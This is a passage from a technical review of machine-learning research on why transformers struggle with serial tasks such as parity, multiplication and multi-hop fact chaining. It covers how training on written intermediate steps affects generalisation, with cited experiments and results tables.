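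Making the network wider is a poor substitute for depth. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that, with a fixed number of layers, the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length to get beyond TC0. Letting the number of layers grow with the logarithm of the length is enough for some problems that are probably outside TC0. For example, a network that combines 16 swaps in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, finishes in four rounds. Doubling the number of swaps adds one round.

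*Let Me Think!* (2025) explains that finding out whether a path connects two points in a graph is probably also too serial for a fixed number of layers. But all these results concern inputs that grow without limit, so they don't give the length at which a six-layer network must fail. They also depend on numerical precision. Li and colleagues prove that if the number of bits stays constant, a transformer can't even tell whether a long enough string has an odd number of 1s.

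*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that written steps helped language models on problems that probably can't be solved quickly in parallel, but not on problems in TC0. This fits the theory. The paper also cites an experiment in which OpenAI's code-writing model Codex became two to three times less likely to succeed with each extra string operation. That is weaker support for the theory, because Codex writes its program one token at a time, with a new forward pass for each token.

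### How many layers a chain of lookups needs

Yao and colleagues derive a minimum number of layers for multi-hop questions:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

L is the number of layers, k the number of hops, p the number of bits in each stored number, d the width of the network and H the number of attention heads per layer. The argument has four steps:

1. In "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", the relations come before the name. Each position draws only on earlier tokens, so what the model computes before the name is the same for everyone.
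2. Four tokens remain from the name onwards. At each one, every head in every layer can bring forward d numbers of p bits. The last four positions therefore receive at most 4LpdH bits about the relations.
3. Those bits have to distinguish all the different functions that a chain of k relations could produce. Yao and colleagues construct two relations that produce at least 1.5^k such functions, which takes more than k/2 bits.
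4. So 4LpdH must be at least k/2, and rearranging this gives the formula.

The proof assumes that the model's attention pattern doesn't depend on whom the question is about. It also covers the worst case, and some sets of relations allow shortcuts with fewer layers.

The bound is far too loose to explain the experiments. The smallest GPT-2 has a width of 768 and 12 heads per layer. With 16-bit numbers, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the formula requires a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops. The bound implies that the required depth eventually grows in proportion to k, but not that four hops need more layers than two hops do.

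Measurements inside the network are better evidence. Yao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify each person on a four-hop chain from the model's internal states. Only the states at the last token before the answer contained information about all of them. The researchers then replaced the state at that token with one from a question whose chain differed in one person. Changing the person reached after one hop had the largest effect in the first layer, while changing the person reached after two hops mattered mainly in the second and third. People further along the chain mattered in deeper layers, so the model appears to follow the chain layer by layer.

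They also trained shallower networks on the smaller data set, using training sets that were large enough for the 12-layer model. Accuracy on new questions of the same kind was as follows:

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

Networks needed about one more layer for each extra hop to reach 95% accuracy, and those with too few layers were less accurate on familiar questions. Yao and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. They used one training-set size for each number of hops, so more data might have helped the shallow networks.

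### A rule that answers identify but training misses

Parity shows how a network can fail to learn a function that it can compute. In the earlier parity tasks, every digit mattered, so a model could count all the 1s. In this version, only a secret subset of the digits matters, and the model has to work out which ones.

Suppose the input has five bits, and the answer is 1 if bits 1, 2 and 4 contain an odd number of 1s, and otherwise 0. For the input 01010, those bits are 0, 1 and 1, so the answer is 0. The table shows how often various rules give the right answer over all 32 inputs.

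| Rule | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Copy bit 1 | 50% |
| Parity of bits 1 and 2 | 50% |
| Parity of bits 1, 2 and 3 | 50% |
| Parity of bits 1, 2 and 4 | 100% |

A rule that uses only two of the three secret bits does no better than chance. Training makes small adjustments that lower the loss, but here getting closer to the right subset of bits doesn't lower it.

A trace lets a learner identify the secret bits one at a time. In the format of *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the trace for 01010 is 0, 1, 0, which is the parity after one, two and three secret bits. The first token always equals bit 1 and matches any other bit only half the time. Each later token depends on the token before it and one more input bit. When 15 of 30 bits are secret, there are about 155 million possible subsets, but a learner with the trace only has to choose among at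 most 30 bits at each of 15 steps, or at most 450 candidates in all.

The answers do contain enough information to identify the subset. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, point out that the examples can be solved as simultaneous equations. If you know the rule is a parity, about 40 random examples would nearly always be enough for 30 bits. The difficulty comes from learning by gradients, which measure how the average loss changes as each weight changes.

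Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. An earlier theorem that Kim and Suzuki use shows how little the gradient can then reveal:

variance of the gradient across possible secret subsets ≤ F² / N

F is an upper bound on the size of the model's own gradients, and N is the number of possible subsets. If 32 of 64 bits are secret, N is about 1.8 × 10^18, and the choice of subset typically changes the gradient by less than a billionth of F. Ordinary rounding errors could hide a difference that small.

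This bound applies to an average over all possible inputs. In a finite sample, different parities look slightly correlated by chance, which weakens the proof that parity is hard to learn. Kim and Suzuki note that, oddly, parity may therefore become harder to learn as the sample grows.

They also compared answer-only and step-by-step training on 100,000 examples of 64 bits. Both models applied a one-layer transformer repeatedly to its own output, so both could do the serial work. When the loss covered only the final answer, the model stopped improving almost at once on the task with 32 secret bits and did no better than guessing. When the loss covered every intermediate parity and training supplied the correct earlier steps, the model solved the task. Extra computation was therefore not enough without a training signal about how to use it.

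The same problem appeared in a much larger network. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, trained transformers the size of BERT-base, a standard language model, on inputs in which half the bits were secret. The model learned the 32-bit task easily with intermediate labels, but learned nothing about it in over two million training steps without them. Wies and colleagues also prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a neural network given intermediate labels can efficiently learn some tasks that no polynomial-time method can learn from answers alone.

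The negative result for parity itself is narrower, covering only training on the gradient of the whole data set. Wies and colleagues acknowledge that training on small batches can learn parities from specially designed starting weights. In practice, networks start from random weights.

### How many parity examples are enough

Wen and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can represent the parity of a secret subset of the input bits, so a lack of layers isn't the obstacle. They also prove that if the network has limited memory and makes only a fixed number of passes over the data, the number of examples it needs to learn the parity from answers alone grows exponentially with the number of secret bits. With written steps, the number of examples needed grows almost in proportion to the length of the input.

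Their experiments showed a similar difference. With 100-bit inputs and fresh examples, a one-layer answer-only model failed to learn the task within the limit of ten million examples once there were four secret bits. A trace-trained model of the same size succeeded with up to 100 secret bits.

Repeating a smaller data set can make answer-only training succeed. With 20-bit inputs, six bits of which were secret, most of the transformers tested reached perfect accuracy within 1,000 passes over 10,000 examples, about 1% of all possible inputs. Trace training needed five passes. A four-layer model also succeeded with 50,000 examples but failed with a million, where its training loss stayed high. Wen and colleagues don't give the number of passes for that comparison. If both runs had the same number of steps, the model saw each example in the larger set one-twentieth as often, which could explain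 the failure. Charton and Kempe saw a similar drop in performance on their remainder task when they increased the number of distinct examples but kept the training budget fixed.

In the successful answer-only runs, the model's attention gradually narrowed to a few tokens while its loss barely changed, and then accuracy jumped. With traces, this happens much sooner because each step depends on only two earlier tokens.

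Newer work shows that the form of the trace also matters. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), transformers learned parities of 100-bit inputs from traces. When every trace took the secret bits in the same order, the number of examples needed hardly depended on the number of secret bits. When the order varied from example to example, it grew roughly in proportion to that number. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) extends the theory to the parity of all the bits. Its guarantee for learning with traces is much better than its guarantee for learning without them, though a weak guarantee doesn't prove that learning is hard.

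### Why the middle digits of a product are hard

Multiplication is a less artificial example. Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, written with the units digit first. They use the example 8331 × 5015 = 41779965. To find each digit of the answer, one can add the products of pairs of digits, add the carry, and keep the last digit of the total.

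| Digit of the answer, units first | 5 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of digits to multiply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total including the carry | 5 | 16 | 19 | 49 | 27 | 17 | 41 | 4 |
| Did the answer-only model learn this position? | yes | yes | yes, later | no | no | no | no | yes |

The model got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole answers. Whole-answer accuracy was equally low on the training problems, so there was no generalisation gap. Neither 60 passes over the data nor a 12-layer network helped.

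The two-layer network could do the calculation, however. Bai and colleagues trained another copy with written steps and removed eight tokens from the start of those steps after each pass through the training data, until none were left. This model reached 100% accuracy while writing only the answer. Its first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions, and its second layer collected the ones it needed. The answer-only model hadn't learned these connections.

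In another version, they kept the answer-only format but added a loss that trained the second layer to predict the totals in the table, and accuracy was 99%. Since the same small network succeeded in both cases, the original failure came from training. Bai and colleagues didn't vary the number of examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether more would have fixed it. The 80,800 they used are only about 0.1% of the 81 million possible products. They cite a model with two billion parameters that levelled off at 95%, so answer-only training doesn't always fail so completely on this task.

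*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes their account of the difficulty, arguing that digits that need to interact are far apart only because the numbers are written in a line. In a two-dimensional layout, a network that repeatedly applies a local rule can multiply with just 321 parameters. This supports the view that the function isn't too complex, but people who understood long multiplication chose the layout.

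### How many tokens matter together

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general measure of what makes such tasks hard to learn. A task's globality degree is the smallest number of input tokens that a learner must consider together, in addition to knowing how often each token occurs in the input, to predict the answer noticeably better than by guessing. These counts are enough when the answer depends on the parity of all the bits, so that task counts as easy by this measure. When the answer depends on the parity of a secret subset, the learner generally needs all the bits in that subset.

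Their main example is the cycle task. The input lists the links in a graph that is either one ring of 2n points or two separate rings of n points each. The model must predict whether two marked points are connected. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n.

GPT-2-style transformers with 10, 25 and 85 million parameters took roughly exponentially longer to learn the task as n grew. The smallest model couldn't learn it for n = 7 or more in 100,000 steps of 512 fresh examples each, about 51 million in total. A shortage of data or variety can't easily explain this, since every step used new graphs the same size as the test graphs.

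Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing only if the globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They call this limit the globality barrier. They have proved it for one case, a version of the cycle task with three rings, under technical assumptions about training. They extend the proof to models that can write extra tokens but get no training signal about what to write. As in Kim and Suzuki's parity experiment, the extra room to compute doesn't solve the problem.

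### Which generalisation gaps these limits can explain

Depth alone can't explain why the answer-only model failed on ten-number lists in the subsequence experiment. The model was nearly always right on lists of four and sixteen, so it had enough layers for those lengths. Lists of ten need no more depth than lists of sixteen, because adding six copies of a list's smallest number to its end turns a list of ten into a list of sixteen with the same answer.

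The ball-swapping results fit a depth limit better. The ordinary seven-layer network was perfect on up to ten swaps but failed most problems with 11 to 19. Any network with a fixed number of layers probably has to fail at some length. But combining 19 swaps in pairs would take only five rounds, so seven layers may have been enough, and the network may have failed because training on short problems taught it a method that didn't work on longer ones. The recurrent networks also failed eventually, so more depth alone doesn't remove the gap.

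Failures of learning could explain the results where accuracy was low even on familiar problems, such as multiplication, secret-subset parity and perhaps equation restoration. The need for very many examples could explain the results on multi-hop questions.

A task that is hard to learn can also produce a gap indirectly, if the network learns an easier rule that works on the training distribution. Abbe and colleagues found signs of this in a simpler version of their task, with 24 links drawn at random among 24 points. A transformer passed 80% accuracy after about 2,000 steps, but it seemed to rely on clues such as how many links each point had. That clue is useless in the cycle task, where every point has two links. A model trained on random graphs could therefore do well on new random graphs but fail on the cycle task.

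Something similar may have happened with subsequences, where a general method may be harder to learn than separate rules for lists of four and sixteen. One could test this by training on the same lists with an extra loss for the intermediate lengths, as Bai and colleagues did for multiplication, while the model still writes only the answer. If accuracy on lists of ten rose sharply, the network already had enough layers, and training on final answers alone had failed to produce a general method.

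## How training on intermediate steps compares

The test proposed above would train a model on intermediate results that it never writes. In trace training, the model also writes those results at test time. It is corrected on each step during training and has a separate forward pass for each one. Trace training therefore addresses both kinds of weakness described above, that the answers fit too many functions and that the network can't compute or can't learn the right one. Its advantage over answer-only training shows roughly how much those weaknesses reduce performance.

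### An error bound built from single steps

Liang and colleagues consider a model that has learned single steps but has never trained on the whole task, with or without traces. At test time it takes one step at a time, and each output becomes part of the input to the next. They prove that

final loss ≤ (B × k / log 2) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

T is the number of steps and k is the number of tokens in each. R₁ is the model's expected loss on the first step, R₂ its expected loss on the second when the first is correct, and so on. B is the largest possible loss on one token. In words, the loss on the unseen task is at most a constant times the sum of the losses on familiar steps, and the constant doesn't grow with the number of steps.

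The proof looks for the first mistake:

1. If every step before the last is right, the model has the same text in front of it as in a correct trace, so its loss on the answer is just its loss on the last step.
2. If a step is wrong, the model preferred a wrong token somewhere, so it gave the right one a probability of at most one half. This costs at least log 2 on that token, or (log 2)/k averaged over the step. The chance of a mistake at step i is therefore at most k × R_i / log 2.
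3. A mistake costs at most B in the final answer. Adding up the steps gives the formula.

Here is a three-step example with operations from their experiments. "Substitute" swaps α with β and γ with δ.

| Step | Operation | String before | String after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Duplicate each letter | αγ | ααγγ |
| 2 | Reverse | ααγγ | γγαα |
| 3 | Substitute | γγαα | δδββ |

If a model gets each of these three steps wrong 2% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake is at most 2% + 2% + 2% = 6%, however the mistakes are related. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. The model should therefore get at least 94% of such problems right without having trained on this sequence of steps.

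The formula for losses gives a looser limit. If B is 4.6 and each step is a single token with an expected loss of 0.02, the final loss is at most 0.40. If each step has 20 tokens with the same average loss, the limit rises to 8, which is uninformative because it exceeds the largest possible loss.

The theorem doesn't help with an answer-only model, because the whole task is a single step and the model's loss on that step is what we want to know.

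Liang and colleagues also show that, with n training examples of each step, the part of the bound due to limited data is proportional to √(T/n), where T is the number of steps. Doubling the number of steps therefore requires about twice as many examples of each to keep that part the same. This is much slower than the roughly tenfold growth per hop in the answer-only experiments, although the comparison is between a theoretical guarantee and a measurement.

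The guarantee holds only if the training steps resemble the steps that the new task requires. Otherwise the bound has an extra term for the mismatch at each step. Training on traces is still subject to distribution shift, but the shift is in single steps rather than whole tasks, and is often smaller.

### Results on strings and word problems

To test the theory, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on strings of six Greek letters. Their Atom-Task has five operations: the three above, plus removing consecutive repeats and moving the first letter to the end. Each training set contained about 5,000 steps in total. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

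| Training problems | Format | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Answer-only | 10.9% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| | Trace | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Three steps | Answer-only | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| | Trace | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three and five steps | Answer-only | 51.0% | 26.6% | 12.2% | 5.7% |
| | Trace | 100% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |

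After training on three-step problems, the answer-only model dropped 71 points from three-step to nine-step problems, while the trace-trained model dropped 20. One-step problems have almost no working to show, so the two training formats contain nearly the same information. The difference between 10.9% and 91.8% probably comes mostly from doing the operations one by one during testing.

The answer-only models could score higher with more data. They were trained on at most 5,000 examples, while the multi-hop experiments needed tens of thousands or even millions.

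With traces, more data did narrow the gap. These results are for training on three-step problems:

| Training problems | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | Gap between 3 and 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 170 | 91.9% | 78.0% | 58.7% | 33 points |
| About 330 | 95.3% | 84.3% | 65.9% | 29 points |
| About 830 | 98.1% | 91.4% | 80.4% | 18 points |
| About 1,670 | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 10 points |

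The steps in long problems were still harder than those in short ones. If a nine-step problem were no harder than three three-step problems in a row, the model trained on all 1,670 would score about 98%, but it scored 79%. Repeated duplication can make the strings longer than any in training, and the list of remaining operations is longer too. This kind of mismatch adds the extra term to the bound.

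In another test, each model's training data included one of the operations only in one-step problems. Trace-trained models still scored between 67% and 87% on nine-step problems. When the restricted operation was moving the first letter to the end, the trace-trained model scored 80% and the answer-only model scored 10%.

The content of the trace also matters. The full format restates the current string and the remaining operations at every step. Without these restatements, average accuracy hardly changed on three-step tasks but fell from 85% to 68% on seven-step tasks. Wang and colleagues likewise found that incomplete traces provided only part of the benefit.

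On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems in words, Liang and colleagues compared the formats after fine-tuning on 30,000 similar problems:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Answer-only training | Trace training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 2.5% | 8.2% | 39.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.4% | 19.4% | 79.2% |

Answer-only training lowered Qwen's score from 64% to 19%. The original model had probably been writing out its working, and the new training taught it to stop. The drop may therefore reflect the loss of written steps at test time more than what the model learned from the answers.

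The researchers also chose training problems that differed from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of answer. The trace-trained models' accuracy hardly changed, but the shifts were mild because the training and test problems come from the same family.

### Why single steps carry over

An intermediate step often depends on only a few tokens. *Learning Minimal Contexts* (2026) hypothesises that models generalise by finding the small set of tokens that is enough to predict the next one. In its experiments, small language models were trained from scratch on arithmetic and tested on problems entirely outside the training distribution, and the influence of each input token on the output was measured. Models trained on traces of intermediate steps learned to rely on small, stable sets of relevant tokens, and they generalised well. A uniform input format at test time helped further, while worked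 examples in the prompt were unnecessary.

This fits the theorem, because a step that uses only three tokens can look the same in a long problem as in a short one, even if the two problems have little else in common.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a trace-trained model can still fit its training data by relying on text outside the current subtask. This shortcut fails when that text changes. The model could represent the right rule, but it learns the shortcut because the shortcut is simpler. A recursive model can't use this shortcut because it solves each subtask in a separate context. In theory, the two approaches perform about equally well on familiar problems, so in-distribution accuracy wouldn't reveal the difference.

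Traces also leave some difficulties in place when a token matters twice, as in the tasks with path ambiguity described earlier.

Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, studied what training on traces changes inside a network. They used the same design as the grokking experiment, with the middle entity as the trace for each two-hop question. With traces, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy on new combinations of familiar facts after about 4,000 training steps, and it also learned to chain withheld facts.

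The trace-trained network identified the middle entity at layer 3 for familiar facts, two layers earlier than the answer-only network, and at layer 5 for withheld ones. It then output the entity, so the second lookup could restart at the first layer and use the facts stored there. Even a two-layer network could learn to do this.

Training on fewer two-hop questions per atomic fact could make the model generalise to withheld facts sooner, although too few prevented it from learning the pattern. Yao, Ren and colleagues suggest that the model takes longer to memorise a larger set before it learns the general method.

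Their theory is less convincing than their experiments. It includes the bound

generalisation error ≤ √(2R² × D / N)

N is the number of training examples, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the test and training distributions, and R limits how much the loss varies. If this were true, enough data would close the gap for any shift with a finite divergence, even with answer-only training.

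More training data doesn't by itself shrink the gap between training and test error when the task shifts. Suppose a rule for predicting coin tosses always guesses heads, and heads come up in 50% of training tosses but only 10% of test tosses. The rule is wrong 50% of the time in training and 90% of the time in the test, however many training tosses there are. The proof uses the divergence for a single example where it needs the divergence for a sample of N examples, which is N times as large. When this is corrected, N cancels out.

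### Reasoning for longer than the training traces

Yao, Ren and colleagues also trained a model on single facts and two-hop traces, then gave it three-hop questions, which it couldn't answer. When they split each question into two overlapping two-hop questions, the model did well, so it could do each lookup but hadn't learned to continue to a third hop. After they added three-hop traces to the training data, accuracy rose above 90% on both familiar and withheld facts.

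The Atom-Task models went from three steps to nine with far less trouble. Starting from a pretrained model may have helped, and the trace format probably did too. Each line of an Atom-Task trace lists the remaining operations, so the next one is always first. In the three-hop questions, the relations stay where they are and the model has to work out which comes next, including one in a position it has never had to use.

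Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, calculate when a model can continue past its training traces. Their model has to estimate the coefficients of a linear formula from data points in its prompt. Each trace shows K steps of gradient descent, a method that improves the estimate a little at a time, and the model learns to predict the next estimate. In the limit of large problems, it learns the exact method, and so can continue beyond K steps, if

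M × (K − 1) / D > the larger of 1 and D/L

With 96 coefficients and 192 data points per problem, the model needs more than 96 training problems if the traces have two steps, and more than 24 if they have five. With 60 data points per problem and two-step traces, it needs 154 problems. One-step traces don't count towards these numbers, because they all start from an estimate of zero and can't show how the next estimate depends on the current one.

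When each problem has few data points, adding traces at first raises the error on long calculations, because the partly learned method magnifies its own mistakes. The error falls again once there are enough traces. The formula that predicts this applies to a highly simplified network, but experiments with ordinary attention showed the same general pattern.

### Large losses under other shifts

Zhao and colleagues conclude that reasoning in traces is largely a "mirage". They trained small language models from scratch on four-letter strings with two operations. One replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. Every problem applies two operations in a row, and the trace gives the string after the first operation.

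| Training sequences | Test sequence | Trace correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except move, move | Move, move | 100% | 0.01% |
| All except replace, replace | Replace, replace | 100% | 0.01% |
| Replace, move | Move, replace | 0% | 100% |
| Move, replace | Replace, move | 0% | 100% |

In the last two rows, the model follows the order it learned in training. This gives the wrong intermediate string but the right answer, because both orders turn ABCD into OPQN. A test that checked only the answers would have counted this as perfect generalisation.

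The first two rows are weaker evidence against traces than they look. In the first, every training sequence that began with "move" had "replace" second, so the model could ignore the name of the second operation, and it seems to have done so. Models trained on traces still need varied training data. Pruthi and colleagues trained on hundreds of sequences of six operations, where ignoring an operation's name would lead to errors, and their trace-trained models were nearly perfect on new sequences.

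The training data in the string-length test also lacked variety, since every string had four letters. The models scored 0% on strings of two, three, five and six letters, often adding or dropping letters to write traces of the length seen in training. Training that grouped strings into segments of varying length improved the results.

Larger models showed similar weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B on the same kind of task, then added, deleted or changed tokens in the questions. Accuracy fell from 100% with no noise to nearly zero at 30% noise.

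A few examples of the new kind often fixed the problem. In the experiments on small models, accuracy on a new sequence of operations recovered quickly when such examples made up only about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data.

### Results that change with longer training

Testing a trace-trained model too early can also understate how well it will eventually generalise. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned pretrained models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long traces, then tested them on other subjects. On programming, science and following instructions, accuracy often fell at first, then recovered and passed its starting level. After a single pass over the data, the gains on some of these tests were small or negative, so a researcher who stopped there would have concluded that the training didn't generalise.

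They also compared different ways of spending 640 training updates on Qwen3-14B-Base. The scores are for AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science):

| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| About 20,000 problems, one pass | 48.0% | 45.4% | 46.8% |
| About 2,500 problems, eight passes | 61.7% | 51.7% | 59.9% |
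| About 20,000 problems, eight passes | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% |

The first two trained models processed the same number of examples, and the one trained on an eighth as many distinct problems did better on all three tests. The last model processed eight times as many examples, in larger batches. Its results show that adding distinct problems still helped when training also included enough passes over them.

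When the learning rate stayed high, longer training eventually reduced accuracy across most subjects. Smaller models gained less from the same traces, and sometimes learned to write at length without reasoning better.

These runs don't show how answer-only training would develop, because they all used written steps. Even the data that Ren and colleagues label "NoCoT" include step-by-step summaries. But the runs are a reason to be cautious about comparisons from short training, such as the subsequence experiment and the GSM8K comparison above. Both made only one pass over their data, and longer training could change the size of the difference between the two formats.

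### Steps in training but not in the output

Some methods use traces in training without making the model write them at test time. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) start with a model trained on full traces and gradually remove the steps during training until the model writes only the answer. The multiplication experiment described earlier used a similar schedule, and its model got every product right without writing any steps. The experiment used only four-digit numbers, however, so it doesn't show whether models trained this way generalise to shifted problems.

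Yao, Ren and colleagues found a hint that networks trained on intermediate steps might be able to answer without writing those steps out. They ran such a network's layers twice in a row, with a blank token where the middle entity would normally appear, and it could still predict the final answer. The network had learned a lookup that it could reuse, much as a looped transformer reuses its layers.

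Continuous traces are a compromise between written and hidden steps. The model produces a short series of vectors and takes each one back as input, so it still gets several forward passes before it answers. The Coconut method replaces the written steps one at a time with vectors during training. CODI gives a model a fixed number of vectors and trains it to match the internal states of a model that writes its steps.

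Yerram, He and Choi (2026), in *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*, propose a third method, C-MTP. Each vector is the average of the embeddings of a few trace tokens, and the model learns to predict those tokens. They compared it with CODI and ordinary traces on Llama-3.2-1B:

| Problems and traces | Average written trace | Written traces | CODI | C-MTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, equations only | 27 tokens | 62% | 53% (6 vectors) | 53% (12 vectors) |
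| GSM8K, sentences | 70 tokens | 54% | 48% (6 vectors) | 43% (34 vectors) |
| MATH, full solutions | 350 tokens | 24% | 10% (10 vectors) | 7% (164 vectors) |

Both continuous methods came fairly close to written traces on the simplest problems but fell far behind on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. There, C-MTP often produced the right words but made arithmetic mistakes that carried through the rest of the calculation.

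The choice of method also affected generalisation. Over half of the GSM8K-style training problems share 100 structures, so a model can score well by learning the common ones. Yerram and colleagues held some structures out of training. On new structures, C-MTP scored 42.9% and CODI 27.1% with three steps, and 24.0% and 13.8% with four. The researchers think CODI overfits the training structures. This test compared only the two continuous methods, so it doesn't show how much accuracy either loses by not writing out its steps.

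### What traces cost

A person or another model has to work out the steps in every trace. Yao, Ren and colleagues describe collecting or generating long, complex traces as the bottleneck in training. They note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason at length, collected about 600,000 traces.

The traces don't have to be perfect. When Liang and colleagues deleted or altered a step in half of the training traces for GSM8K, Qwen's accuracy fell only from 79% to 76%. In the two-hop experiments, errors in fewer than a fifth of the second steps did little harm, but errors in both steps of the same trace did much more. This tolerance reduces the work of checking traces, but not the work of producing them.

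Written steps also make every answer take more time and compute. For the small models above, the average trace ranged from 27 tokens for a simple word problem to 547 for a competition problem, compared with a few tokens for an answer alone. Continuous traces avoid much of this extra computation when they use only six or ten vectors, but the model still has to learn from written traces first.

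## Large pretrained models that answer without reasoning

Most of the experiments so far trained a small network on a single task. Models pretrained on vast amounts of text can now answer some multi-step questions immediately, and newer models mostly do better than older ones. But like the small networks, they still have trouble chaining facts. We also can't infer from their progress what more answer-only data would do, because developers change many other things between models.

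### What pretraining hides

Testing a large pretrained model without written steps measures how well it answers immediately, but doesn't isolate the effect of training on answers alone. The model's training text includes textbooks, worked solutions and explanations, so it has already learned from many reasoning traces, which may also improve its immediate answers. In the multiplication experiment described earlier, a network that had practised with written steps learned to do without them.

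Measuring a generalisation gap also requires knowing which problems resemble the training data, and for most large models nobody outside the developer can tell. For example, a model asked "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" might identify John Lennon and then Yoko Ono, or its training data might include a page that answers the whole question.

The earlier experiments that fine-tuned pretrained models (Phi-3.5 on equations, Llama 3 8B on programs and Qwen on word problems) controlled only the last stage of training.

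### Two invented facts in separate documents

One way to avoid the problem is to teach a pretrained model facts that no web page contains. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 pairs, the training data included both facts and the two-hop question "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both with and without written steps. For the other 243 pairs, they trained the models only on the individual facts, then tested them on the two-hop questions. Each fact and each answered question appeared in 30 wordings, giving 68,580 training examples.

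The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four recalled the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps, but without written steps their accuracy was at chance. For the two models whose loss the researchers could measure, the loss on the right city was about the same as on a city taken from another question, so there was no sign of partial learning either.

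This experiment repeats the test of withheld facts with a pretrained model instead of a small network trained from scratch, and the result is the same. However, the training set had only 450 distinct two-hop questions for 1,386 facts, or about one for every three facts, whereas the grokking experiment used at least 3.6 per fact. The 30 wordings added examples but no new questions. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that so few questions per fact may not have been enough to make the models learn to chain facts, and they didn't vary the ratio.

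The researchers tested whether the models stored the facts in the wrong order, with the second fact in a lower layer than the first. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, the order would be right about half the time, so a wrong order alone should leave accuracy near 50%. They still forced the right order in Llama by training layers 0 to 12 on the first facts and layers 12 to 24 on the second. The loss on two-hop questions improved slightly but stayed close to chance. Training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts, so the test wasn't clean. Adding a loss that rewarded the model for representing the middle person at layer 10 worked on the training questions but not on new ones.

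They hypothesise that the model learns "Hay" as a word to output after "Russ's spouse is", and that this internal form doesn't work as the input to another lookup. Fu and colleagues found a similar fault in their looped network, where the second loop received the right entity in a form it couldn't use.

### When pretrained models do combine facts

Balesni and colleagues found three conditions in which models could answer without writing steps:

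| Source of the two facts | Accuracy without written steps |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both invented, given in the prompt | Above chance |
| First invented, second known from pretraining | About 20% |

If a model succeeds when both facts appear in the same training document, that is weak evidence that it chains them. If Russ, Hay and Showing always appear together, the model can learn a direct link from Russ to Showing. When both facts are in the prompt, the model doesn't have to retrieve them from its weights, which is the step that was hard for small networks.

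The last row is much better evidence. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B about 20 invented facts at a time, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked two-hop questions, such as who created her favorite language. They repeated this with 17 sets of facts and included no two-hop questions in the fine-tuning. The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, such as who created Scala. It is unlikely to answer a two-hop question correctly without knowing the real fact, so its score of 20% is nearly a third of what it could have achieved.

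No document could have linked an invented person to the creator of Scala, so the model must have combined the facts itself. It isn't known why it could do this when the second fact was real but not when it was invented. One possible explanation is that training must already have used a fact as the second step, as was true for the small networks of Ye and colleagues. Web text has probably often referred to Scala indirectly and then said something about it, but no text had done this for Hay. Balesni and colleagues always put the invented fact first, so their results can't confirm this explanation. Reversing the order would be a simple test.

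### Real facts and shortcuts

Questions about real facts are closer to ordinary use, but they allow shortcuts. A model asked which language people speak in the country where Pelé was born may answer "Portuguese" because that word often appears near Pelé's name, without identifying Brazil.

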